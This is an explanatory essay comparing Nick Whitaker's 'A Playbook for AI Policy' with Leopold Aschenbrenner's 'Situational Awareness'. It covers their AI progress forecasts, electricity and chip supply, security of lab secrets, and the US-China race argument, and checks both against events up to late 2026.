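# Nick Whitaker's "A Playbook for AI Policy" and Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" compared

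## The two documents and how they are connected

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* is a 165-page series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published online in June 2024. He forecasts AI far more capable than any human expert within the decade and a contest between the United States and China to build it. Nick Whitaker's *A Playbook for AI Policy* is a 30-page report that the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, published in July 2024. Whitaker sets out what the federal government should do to keep the American lead in AI and guard against the technology's dangers. He cites Aschenbrenner's essays and makes several of the same arguments, though for different readers and in a much calmer tone.

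### The authors

Aschenbrenner comes from Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated first in his class at 19, according to Goldman's (2025) Fortune profile, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*. He worked for the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, until FTX collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to steer AI systems much smarter than people. The usual method of shaping a model's behaviour relies on people to grade its answers, and it may stop working when people can no longer understand those answers.

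OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. According to Goldman, he said on a podcast two months later that he had shared a brainstorming document on safety and security with three outside researchers for comment, and that this was normal practice at the company at the time. He believes the real cause was a memo in which he called OpenAI's protection against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient". An OpenAI spokesperson denied that his security concerns led to his departure. The dispute is relevant to the essays because the poor security of AI labs is one of their main subjects.

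He then founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI. Aschenbrenner names as its anchor investors Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. By October 2025 the fund, also called Situational Awareness, managed more than $1.5 billion, and a spokesperson told Goldman that it held almost all of his net worth. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* that the fund lost most of its value in July 2026 and sold its portfolio to the hedge fund Citadel. According to Butcher in *Morning Coffee*, it was still up 88% for the year after the third quarter. The fund's returns are a poor test of a forecast about superintelligence, but they show how much money Aschenbrenner has staked on his own argument since shortly after he published it.

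Whitaker came to AI from the study of economic growth. He is a founder and editor of *Works in Progress*, a magazine about science, technology and economics that became part of Stripe in 2022. The Manhattan Institute's *Nick Whitaker* page also lists earlier fellowships at the RAND Corporation and the Hudson Institute, both policy research organisations. Jakub Kraus interviewed him about the playbook for the Center for AI Policy's podcast and asked what he had learned from that background. Whitaker said that AI could become the largest single driver of growth, since it might come up with new ideas by itself, and that people have always used new technology in war as well as in commerce. Both points are in the playbook. Kraus also introduced him as chief operating officer of an AI investment fund in the Bay Area, which he did not name, so Whitaker too had a professional stake in the industry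 he was writing about.

### What each document argues

Both documents discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Whitaker defines as systems that match or beat people at cognitive tasks across domains and could automate much of the economy. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The labs that build frontier models have two kinds of secrets to protect. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished training methods that produce a better model from the same computing power. Whitaker thinks the methods matter more, because a thief with only the weights can do little to improve the model.

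Each essay in "Situational Awareness" builds on the last. Aschenbrenner begins with the growth in the computing power that goes into each new model and in the efficiency of the methods that use it. He estimates that each grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, which is roughly a tripling. With further gains from turning chatbots into agents that work on their own, he finds AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Hundreds of millions of AGIs could then take over AI research and squeeze a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. This "intelligence explosion" would quickly take AI from the human level to superintelligence. The chips, data centres and power plants needed would cost trillions of dollars. He warns that the labs are leaving their secrets open to the Chinese state and that nobody yet knows how to control systems much smarter than their makers. Since superintelligence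 would give its owner a decisive military advantage, he thinks the survival of the free world depends on who builds it first. He concludes that no start-up can handle superintelligence, and that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running its own AGI programme, which he calls the Project.

The argument depends heavily on its early steps. Someone who doubts that AGI is so close, or that automated research would speed up progress so much, has little reason to expect the Project on that timetable.

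Aschenbrenner wrote for people with power and money who had not yet noticed what he thought was coming. Goldman compares his ambition to that of the "Long Telegram", the American diplomat George Kennan's 1946 dispatch on the Soviet Union. Goldman also reports that investors, policymakers and national security officials passed the essays around. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, told Goldman he could imagine a general reading them and deciding to act.

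The playbook is closer to a list. Its first part is a primer for newcomers on how AI reached its present state, how developers test models and control their behaviour, what agents are, and how countries compete over the technology. The second part groups the recommendations under four principles. The first is to keep the American lead. Whitaker would defend the labs against hacking and espionage, admit more foreign researchers, deregulate energy and data-centre construction, speed up domestic chip-making, and tighten export controls, the legal limits on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or persons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs controls on technology with both civilian and military uses, would do the tightening. The second principle is to protect the country from AI-powered threats. He would have the labs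 and the government's AI Safety Institute evaluate every model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, make developers report serious incidents, and press companies that sell custom-made DNA to screen their customers. The third is state capacity, meaning the staff, skills, money and powers a government needs to carry out a policy. He asks for larger budgets for the standards agencies and pay for AI specialists at least 30% above the federal scale. The fourth, human integrity and dignity, covers job losses, deepfake pornography and political advertising.

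Whitaker describes good policy as balancing helping American labs stay ahead against stopping them from endangering national security. He thinks most AI needs no new rules, including software that sorts files or corrects grammar and most systems built for a single task. He also writes that if AI advances more slowly than predicted, his measures will have placed little burden on the industry. Aschenbrenner's proposed government superintelligence project, by contrast, makes sense only if superintelligence is near.

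Whitaker's stated readers are "the next administration" and the lawmakers and staff who draft policy. The presidential election was four months away, so these readers might soon be able to change a visa rule or a budget line, and his recommendations are on that scale. Many name the agency, statute or sum of money involved. Some examples would please conservatives in particular, such as AI for border surveillance and digital tutors for families outside the public schools.

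### Citations, acquaintance and a claim of consultation

The playbook cites the essays directly three times. One citation is under a table of exam results comparing GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, with its successor, GPT-4. On the bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored at the 10th percentile of human candidates and GPT-4 at the 90th; on a standard calculus exam, they scored at the 3rd and 51st. Whitaker credits the table to page 16 of the essays and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4. The citation shows that he had the essays at hand, but he could cite these results for past models without accepting any of Aschenbrenner's forecasts.

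Whitaker says that cyber-espionage may be a greater danger to the labs than dishonest employees, despite the recent arrest of a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI secrets. In note 62 he explains that few employees have access to the most important secrets and that most labs are thought to have serious weaknesses in their computer security. He refers the reader to "Lock Down the Labs", Aschenbrenner's essay on security, for more. In note 69 he cites "Situational Awareness" as a whole for a projection of the electricity that training a single leading model will need by 2030, which he uses to support his case for deregulating energy.

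Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. Whitaker uses a similar comparison without a footnote, writing that the next leap could be like going from a smart high-schooler to a leading professor. He seems to have borrowed the comparison, though it may already have been in common use. An AI governance specialist told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had taken what was "already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. If so, Whitaker and Aschenbrenner could have independently arrived at similar arguments and phrases by talking to the same researchers.

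Whitaker and Aschenbrenner moved in the same circles. Aschenbrenner wrote essays for Whitaker's magazine, *Works in Progress*, while he was a student. The magazine became part of Stripe, whose founders later backed Aschenbrenner's fund. Both the magazine and Aschenbrenner received grants from Emergent Ventures, a programme run by the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen later linked to the playbook. These personal connections do not show who influenced whom.

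Zvi Mowshowitz makes a stronger claim in the 75th issue of his weekly AI newsletter, where he states that the playbook "was written in consultation with Leopold Aschenbrenner". He gives no further detail in the passage. Only Whitaker is named on the title page, and he doesn't thank Aschenbrenner in the body of the report or in the note about its author. He also didn't mention him in the interview with Kraus, though they spent much of it discussing AGI and lab security. Some contact is plausible, because the playbook came out within weeks of the essays and already cites them by page. But Whitaker could have added those citations late in editing, and until he or Aschenbrenner confirms the consultation, Mowshowitz's statement is the only direct evidence for it. Phib, an Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted the passage there, goes further and implies joint authorship by introducing the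 playbook as AI policy "from Nick Whitaker and Leopold Aschenbrenner".

There is little direct commentary on the two documents together, and most of it is by Mowshowitz, who likes most of Whitaker's proposals but dislikes their national-security framing. Any further comparison has to come from reading the documents themselves.

### What only one of them covers

The two documents differ on domestic policy. "A Playbook for AI Policy" has a detailed section on immigration, while "Situational Awareness" has no equivalent. Whitaker reports that about two-thirds of doctoral students in AI and machine learning at American universities come from abroad, and that more of them have been leaving after graduation, most often because of trouble getting long-term residency and permission to work. An Indian citizen with an advanced degree who applied for permanent residence in 2023 faced a projected wait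 of 150 years. Whitaker would exempt people in critical technologies from several of the annual caps on green cards and require security vetting for applicants from adversary countries.

He also wants Congress to strip the diversity provisions from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. These provisions include outreach to businesses owned by women and minorities and the post of chief diversity officer at the National Science Foundation. He thinks the federal government should consider banning deepfake pornography made without the subject's consent, and that candidates should have to disclose their use of AI in campaign material. He would not forbid them to use it, because most video editing may soon involve AI. These are ordinary proposals for a think tank, and Congress could act on any of them without taking a position on superintelligence.

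The intelligence explosion and the Project, however, appear only in "Situational Awareness". Whitaker also sees "no particular reason" for progress to stop at the human level, but he describes a different way past it. A model might learn by trial and error, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did by playing the board game Go against itself, with one system writing computer code and another grading it. That could produce superhuman programmers. He does not consider what would happen if they worked on AI research, which is the step that turns Aschenbrenner's forecast from fast progress into an explosion. He also does not propose that the state build AGI. The closest he comes is to say that Washington may need a new agency or coordinating body to pool what its departments know about AI.

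## Forecasts of AI progress and of the electricity it needs

Aschenbrenner and Whitaker both forecast by extending past trends. The inputs to AI have grown quickly, models have improved steadily along with them, and both expect this to continue for some years. This method lets them predict that models will improve without knowing which discoveries will be responsible. It fails if an input runs out or if adding more of it stops improving models.

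### Aschenbrenner's route to 2027

Aschenbrenner makes his forecast in the first essay of the series, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. He measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the training methods. A method that gets the same performance from a tenth of the computing power counts as a tenfold increase.

Computing power is easier to measure than the efficiency of methods. Estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, imply that OpenAI used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power for GPT-4 as for GPT-2. Aschenbrenner projects growth of half an order of magnitude a year, which continues a trend of about 15 years that comes mostly from companies spending more. For efficiency, he relies on a study of image recognition by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who found that the computing needed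 for a given accuracy fell by about half an order of magnitude a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, but with a wider margin of error because the leading labs no longer publish their methods.

At these rates, four years of growth would amount to four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000. Aschenbrenner's best guess for the end of 2027 is about five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000), with a range of three to six. The extra factor of ten makes sense if the count starts in August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, or if a company builds the $100 billion cluster of chips that he calls plausible. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, so he expects another improvement of that size, which he thinks would probably produce models better than people with doctorates.

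His third driver is "unhobbling", meaning changes that get more out of a model's existing abilities. Developers can have a model work through a problem step by step, give it a web browser, or set several copies to plan and criticise each other's work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested versions of GPT-4 on tasks that require independent action. The base model completed 5% of them, and the version OpenAI released completed 20%. With further training and better tools, the score rose to nearly 40%.

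Aschenbrenner expects the largest gain to come from letting models think for longer. In 2024 they could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens (word fragments), which he equates to a few minutes of human thought. He thinks a little extra training in planning and correcting mistakes might extend this to millions of tokens, or months of work. With the ability to use a computer and some background on the employer, the chatbot would then become a "drop-in remote worker". He admits that unhobbling is the hardest of the three drivers to quantify. He has no long trend line for it, so his date for the arrival of such workers rests largely on his judgement.

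He also says the forecast could fail because the labs were running out of internet text to train on, and repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. He sees "a very real chance things stall out", but thinks the labs will probably find a way for models to learn by practice, as AlphaGo did. In an addendum he explains why he puts so much of the probability of AGI arriving on this decade. By 2030 the largest cluster could cost $1 trillion, which is close to the most that companies or the economy could afford, and designers will have made most of the easy gains from specialised chips. If AGI hasn't come within five to ten years, he thinks it may be a long way off.

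### Whitaker's five years

Whitaker starts from scaling laws, which link a model's size, data and computing power to its performance. He adds in a note that these laws strictly predict only how well a model guesses the next word, and that it is less certain which abilities come with better guesses. Aschenbrenner is more confident about this, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's performance on coding problems was predictable across six orders of magnitude of computing power.

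Whitaker thinks the labs are "poised" to make another leap as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 within five years, or by mid-2029, about a year and a half after Aschenbrenner's date. He finds it "very possible" that the same period will bring agents that resemble remote workers and can work on a complex task for weeks. In his view, agents failed in 2024 mainly because the models made too many mistakes and long tasks have many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without error only 37% of the time, but at 99.9% it will succeed 90% of the time. Modest improvements in the model could therefore make agents useful quite suddenly. Aschenbrenner puts more weight on unhobbling, and thinks the underlying model may not need to be much better than GPT-4.

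Whitaker made a bolder forecast in an August 2024 podcast interview with City Journal (2024), the Manhattan Institute's magazine. He imagined asking an agent for a program and getting it back within a few hours. He admitted that this sounded "quite fanciful" but said it might happen "within one to two years". Coding agents did reach that level within that time.

The two documents differ more in tone than in dates. Aschenbrenner writes, "We are on course for AGI by 2027," and tells readers to "trust the trendline". Whitaker calls sustained progress "highly plausible, if not probable". He gives no year of his own for AGI but reports that the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic are planning for something like AGI before 2030.

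This caution suits a list of measures for Congress. Whitaker argues that the measures would place little burden on the industry if progress slowed. That is true of the evaluations he wants, because a slower industry would train fewer models large enough to need them. The argument is weaker for energy. He told City Journal that more electricity would be good for manufacturers and households in any case, but drilling for gas without an environmental review can harm the people nearby whether or not anyone builds the data centres.

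### Kannegieter's objections

Trent Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) appeared in the national security publication Lawfare two months after the essays. He disputes the starting point as well as the projection. GPT-4 could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, but its accuracy never passed 10% when multiplying numbers of five or more digits. A high-school student can drive and usually won't invent court cases for a legal brief. Kannegieter argues that if models and people have such different strengths, it makes little sense to put them on one scale and predict when models will reach graduate-school level.

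He also thought that language models matched patterns and could not reason. On ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the best model scored 43% in July 2024, while people averaged 84%. He saw no fix for hallucinations, the false but convincing statements that models produce, and noted that Aschenbrenner uses the word once in 165 pages. An automated researcher that sometimes invented its results would build on them, and its work would soon be worthless.

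Kannegieter argues that Aschenbrenner offers little beyond faith that researchers will solve the data problem. Much expert knowledge has never been written down. Computer-generated text can fill the gap only if it resembles the real world, which a developer may be unable to check. Most work lacks the clear win or loss that let AlphaGo practise by playing Go against itself.

Kannegieter cares about the date because governments might act on it. With three years to go, officials could justify nationalising the labs or shutting out foreign researchers, whereas ten more years would give them time for safety research and diplomacy. He cites a survey in which AI researchers thought work like their own would not have an even chance of being automated until 2060. Whitaker also uses surveys of researchers, but stresses that their estimated timelines have been getting shorter.

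Kannegieter also complains that Aschenbrenner puts caveats such as "the error bars are large" behind much more definite headlines. The complaint is fair to the line Kannegieter quotes, in which Aschenbrenner states flatly that "we will have built superintelligence" before the decade ends, but less fair to the essay on AGI, where Aschenbrenner spends several pages on the shortage of data.

### The forecasts in late 2026

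Kannegieter's claim that models cannot reason has proved the least accurate. Philipp Dubach, who compared the essays with later events in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), counts the prediction that models would think for longer among the essays' clearest successes. Within months of their publication, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and other labs followed. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, the best score rose from about 60% when Aschenbrenner wrote to 94% in May 2026. He had predicted that models would master the test "in the next generation or two". Dubach adds that a careful reader of industry research could have made many of the same predictions, and that the new part was combining them into a story with dates.

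Automated research is the harder test, since the intelligence explosion depends on it. In autumn 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario "AI 2027", changed its views as a result. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than employ the best human ones without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Aschenbrenner defined AGI as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer,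 so these forecasters now roughly share his date.

They reached this forecast only recently, after several revisions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. As late as August he gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The November revision depends heavily on METR's estimate for a single company, and Lifland and colleagues warn that they wrote it in a hurry. Their simpler calculations, which give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, also extend recent trends, so their agreement with Aschenbrenner is weaker support than if they had used a different method.

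Other forecasters still expect a longer wait, including Ege Erdil, whose measurements of algorithmic progress both Aschenbrenner and Whitaker cite. Someone can evidently accept the trend in algorithms and still doubt Aschenbrenner's forecast.

The 2027 forecast thus remains open, and looks much stronger than it did when Kannegieter wrote. Whitaker's predictions were easier to meet. His prediction about agents runs until 2029, and the remaining test is whether they can work reliably for weeks without help.

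### From 10 megawatts to 100 gigawatts

In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner estimates how much electricity the trend in computing power will require. He starts from estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, equivalent to roughly 10,000 of the newer H100s. He assumes each H100 needs one kilowatt, including cooling and networking, for a total of 10 megawatts (MW). Growth of half an order of magnitude a year is a tenfold increase every two years, and 1,000 MW is one gigawatt (GW).

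| Year | Chips in the largest cluster (H100 equivalents) | Power | Aschenbrenner's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | 10 MW | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | The Hoover Dam or a large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | A small or medium-sized US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | Over 20% of US electricity production |

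The calculation keeps power per unit of computing constant. Aschenbrenner expects some efficiency gains, but thinks that after an unexpected breakthrough, companies would use the same amount of power and get more computing from it.

Whitaker repeats the power figures and most of the comparisons, but he writes that the 100 GW for 2030 would be "25% of current U.S. energy production". This is too high even as a share of electricity alone. A cluster drawing 100 GW all year would use 876 terawatt-hours (TWh). Aschenbrenner divides this by total US generation of about 4,250 TWh and gets just under 21%. The federal Energy Information Administration put 2023 generation at large power plants at about 4,180 TWh, which gives 21%.

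"Energy" is also a much larger category than electricity, because it includes oil and gas that never reach a power station. The Aspen Economic Strategy Group (2025) attributes most of the recent growth in American primary energy production to oil and gas. The federal figure for that production in 2023 is equivalent to about 30,000 TWh, and 876 TWh is only 3% of it. Whitaker evidently meant electricity, since he repeated the 25% to City Journal and went straight on to argue for "more electricity".

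The forecast for 2026 has held up well. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November, at about 1,037 MW, ahead of SpaceX's Colossus 2 at about 946 MW. These figures cover only the computing equipment, so the sites draw somewhat more in total. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. This almost exactly matches the forecast of tenfold growth every two years, which is equivalent to doubling every 7.2 months.

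Whitaker says he is projecting the power used by one training run, which is not the same as a site's capacity. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, even if no network joins them, and companies may also use a site for experiments and for serving customers. A run could also be spread over several sites. Aschenbrenner calls this a key uncertainty, because finding 1 GW in many places is much easier than finding 100 GW in one.

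The later figures require two more tenfold increases. Dubach lists Meta's planned Hyperion site at 7.5 GW, which would be close to the 2028 figure if Meta builds all of it. None of the projects he lists comes near 100 GW.

### Gas, permits and chip plants

Both authors think the United States can supply this power and point to the Marcellus shale, a gas-bearing rock formation around Pennsylvania. Aschenbrenner says the Marcellus and the neighbouring Utica shale produce about 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day, enough to generate 250 GW in the most efficient plants. He estimates that a 100 GW cluster would need 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in ten months. At the output per well he gives, 1,200 wells would supply only about 83 GW, so drilling enough for 100 GW would take closer to a year. The power plants would cost around $100 billion and take about two years to build.

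Whitaker's evidence is weaker. He supports his case for shale with the 7.9% annual growth in American petroleum production between 2009 and 2019, but American power stations burn very little petroleum. Gas output, which Aschenbrenner says more than doubled in a decade, would have been better evidence.

Whitaker wants fracking to stay legal and energy projects to skip "onerous environmental reviews" where possible. He would use every source from solar to nuclear. In the interview he added that the government should license federal land for energy production, and he proposed that the labs get their power in return for taking security more seriously. Aschenbrenner goes further and would override utility regulation, use federal powers to obtain land and rights of way, and speed up permits for transmission lines, which Whitaker does not discuss. He also says climate pledges, including those of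 Microsoft, Google and Amazon, block the fastest solution. Both want the data centres in the United States, partly to keep them out of the Gulf states.

Companies have since turned to gas on a large scale. Dubach reports that Meta ordered ten gas plants for Hyperion, and that developers across the country were planning more than 250 GW of new gas capacity. According to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, Elon Musk's company xAI rented portable gas generators for its Memphis data centre instead of waiting for the grid, although they cost far more to run than a large power station. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, says the expense is justified because a gigawatt of AI computing can earn $10–12 billion a year, so opening a 400 MW site six months early is worth billions.

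The obstacle has been the supply of gas turbines. Dubach reports that waiting times for large turbines reached six years and that manufacturers had sold their output through 2027. Aschenbrenner said that building enough turbines would be harder than finding the gas, but his two-year estimate for new plants now looks optimistic. Faster permits would help with pipelines and transmission lines but would do little to shorten the wait for turbines.

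Whitaker and Aschenbrenner disagree about how much it matters to make chips in the United States. The country gets most of its advanced chips from Taiwan, and Whitaker wants to move production home. He would exempt factories that receive CHIPS Act money from federal environmental review, which he says could delay construction by at least two years. He would also direct the grants towards the most advanced AI chips and the specialised packaging that connects them to memory. Aschenbrenner thinks domestic chip production would be nice to have but matters less than the location of the data centres. He compares foreign chip plants to foreign uranium deposits, and foreign data centres to nuclear weapons built and stored abroad. Because chip plants are slow and expensive to build in America, he would rather rely on allies such as Japan and South Korea.

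## Lab secrets, China and the role of government

Building data centres in the United States protects the hardware, but a lab's methods can still leave the country through files or employees. Whitaker and Aschenbrenner both think guarding those methods would hold China back more than restricting its supply of chips. A stolen training method improves every model the thief trains afterwards, while stolen weights give the thief one model and a better chip lowers the cost of training.

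### What the secrets are worth

Whitaker writes that stealing two years of algorithmic progress could "easily" improve a rival's models by an order of magnitude at no extra cost. As evidence, he cites Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image recognition, which found that better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every nine months. At that rate, two years of progress would reduce the computing needed by a factor of about 6.3, and a tenfold reduction would take two and a half years.

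In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner uses his rate of half an order of magnitude a year, which does give a factor of ten in two years. He relies partly on the same study as Whitaker. The halving every nine months in Whitaker's footnote is closer to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so Whitaker's conclusion fits Aschenbrenner's rounder figure better.

Aschenbrenner thinks the American lead in methods could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power by the time AGI arrives. He expects further gains from unhobbling, and he thinks the labs are working out how models can keep learning once the internet text runs out. A rival without that discovery could not make up for it by buying chips. He estimates that export controls only triple what Chinese labs pay for computing, and at the rate of progress he assumes, one year of leaked methods would offset that increase.

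This treats the chip controls as a matter of price, but China has also been short of chips. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. If a lab at Horinger stole every American method, it would match American efficiency but still have only about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power. The effects of methods and chips multiply, so it makes little sense to say that one matters more without knowing how much a country has of the other.

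A thief might also lack the practical know-how to use a stolen method. Aschenbrenner replies that Chinese labs have already shown they can manage large training runs, and that someone could explain the missing recipe in an hour-long call.

Whitaker and Aschenbrenner agree about model weights only for the present. Aschenbrenner accepts that a copy of GPT-4 would do little for China, but he most fears the theft of an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion. The thief would not need to know how to improve the model, because the model could do that work itself. Whitaker ranks methods above weights without considering this case.

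### The Linwei Ding case

Whitaker and Aschenbrenner both cite the March 2024 arrest of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He copied source files into the Notes app on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs. Aschenbrenner quotes the indictment's description of this method because he thinks Google probably has the best security of any AI lab.

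A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. The State Department has also imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

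The Ding case supports the claim that AI labs are easy to steal from. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet it went on for almost a year. The case is weaker evidence of spying by the Chinese state. It is also an odd illustration of Whitaker's point about training methods, since Ding took designs for Google's AI chips and the systems that join thousands of them into a supercomputer. Those secrets would mainly help China with hardware.

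### How much security

Whitaker would protect the labs through export law. The State Department's arms regulations, known as ITAR, allow only "U.S. persons" to work with the technology they cover. He thinks ITAR suits the labs poorly because they depend on foreign researchers and because it does not focus on cybersecurity. He prefers BIS's export rules and would have the agency write new ones for companies whose AI has substantial military applications. These companies would have to meet or exceed NIST SP 800-171, a cybersecurity standard for protecting unclassified information held by contractors, universities and other organizations outside the government.

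Aschenbrenner compares the labs' secrets to the blueprints of the B-21 bomber. He thinks the labs could stop ordinary industrial espionage by copying the practices of secretive hedge funds, but he expects China to try much harder once its leaders take AGI seriously. By then, he wants data centres to be cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave. The National Security Agency would regularly try to break in to test security. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that China could probably steal AGI's weights even after a private crash security programme. The expert thought only something like a government project could cut the chance of theft below 10%.

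NIST SP 800-171 is a modest minimum by comparison. Whitaker wants the rules to stop state-sponsored hackers from easily getting the labs' secrets, and he would let BIS require more than the standard, but he does not list the extra measures this would take. Google DeepMind rated its own security at 0 at the time, on a scale from 0 to 4 where level 4 meant some chance of withstanding a determined effort by the most capable states.

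Whitaker and Aschenbrenner also disagree about who has access to the secrets. In a note, Whitaker says that few employees know the important ones, and he cites Aschenbrenner's *Lock Down the Labs*. But in that essay, Aschenbrenner says that thousands of people across the labs have access, with almost no background checks. He thinks only dozens at each lab need to know the details of a given breakthrough. If thousands do have access, a cybersecurity standard would not solve much of the problem, because an employee can remember a method and take a job in Beijing.

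Strict security puts a lab at a disadvantage if its competitors don't adopt it too. In Aschenbrenner's example, a company might refuse measures that slow its research by 10% for fear of its competitors, but the country would be better off with 90% of its progress protected than with all of it stolen. In the City Journal interview, Whitaker suggests one way to address this, which is to offer labs easier access to electricity at home in exchange for better security. Under the playbook itself, however, the security rules would apply whether or not the labs got their electricity.

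### Data centres in the Gulf

The offer would also weaken the labs' main reason for building in the Gulf, which is cheap energy. Whitaker wants advanced models trained in the United States to guard against espionage. Aschenbrenner warns that a Gulf government could take the weights or seize the machines, and that hosting them would give a dictatorship a say in how AGI develops.

Washington did the opposite in 2025 and made AI agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. SemiAnalysis argued that Gulf money would also help pay for data centres in America, and that the region had spare power while American grids were reaching their limits. It also argued that the deals would tie both countries more closely to American technology if Washington enforced tight security. The largest project is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, which the state-owned firm G42 is developing with OpenAI, Nvidia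 and others. DIGITIMES reported a planned capacity of 5 GW and expected the first 200 MW to open in 2026. The full site would have half the power that Aschenbrenner projects for the largest cluster of 2028.

The damage so far has come from a third country, Iran, and security rules for the host government do not protect data centres against missiles. Phenomenal World (2026) reports that Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain after the United States and Israel went to war with it.

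### The argument for a race

Aschenbrenner's case for racing China has four premises: advanced AI will decide military power, China can catch up, a Chinese victory would be very bad, and no agreement to slow down would hold. He defends all four in *The Free World Must Prevail*. Whitaker asserts the first three more briefly and does not discuss the fourth.

Aschenbrenner compares the military advantage superintelligence could bring to the coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the coalition's weapons were 20 or 30 years more advanced, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. He thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military research into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would have the same effect. Such a lead might even let a country destroy an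 enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be used, by tracking submarines and sending swarms of tiny drones after missile launchers. Whitaker expects AI to become "the single key military technology" because it can control weapons, plan operations and help design new arms, but he doesn't claim that it could undermine nuclear deterrence.

How much the leader gains matters here. *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that people who favour racing usually use looser terms. AI could be very useful in war without giving anyone that much control, in which case coming second would be dangerous but survivable. In his response to the essays, Mowshowitz adds that without an intelligence explosion, a lead would still be valuable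 but would not justify the Project.

Aschenbrenner predicted that China could outbuild the United States and steal the algorithms. He thought power would limit the largest clusters more than chips would, and that China's 7-nanometre chips, a generation or more behind the best, would be good enough. China has abundant electricity, but Epoch AI found that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and that its best ones use more energy for the same work. China has therefore been short of chips, which Aschenbrenner expected to be less of a limit than power. Meanwhile, American companies have kept building. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put the biggest firms' spending on computing clusters this year at about $670 billion, or 2% of the American economy.

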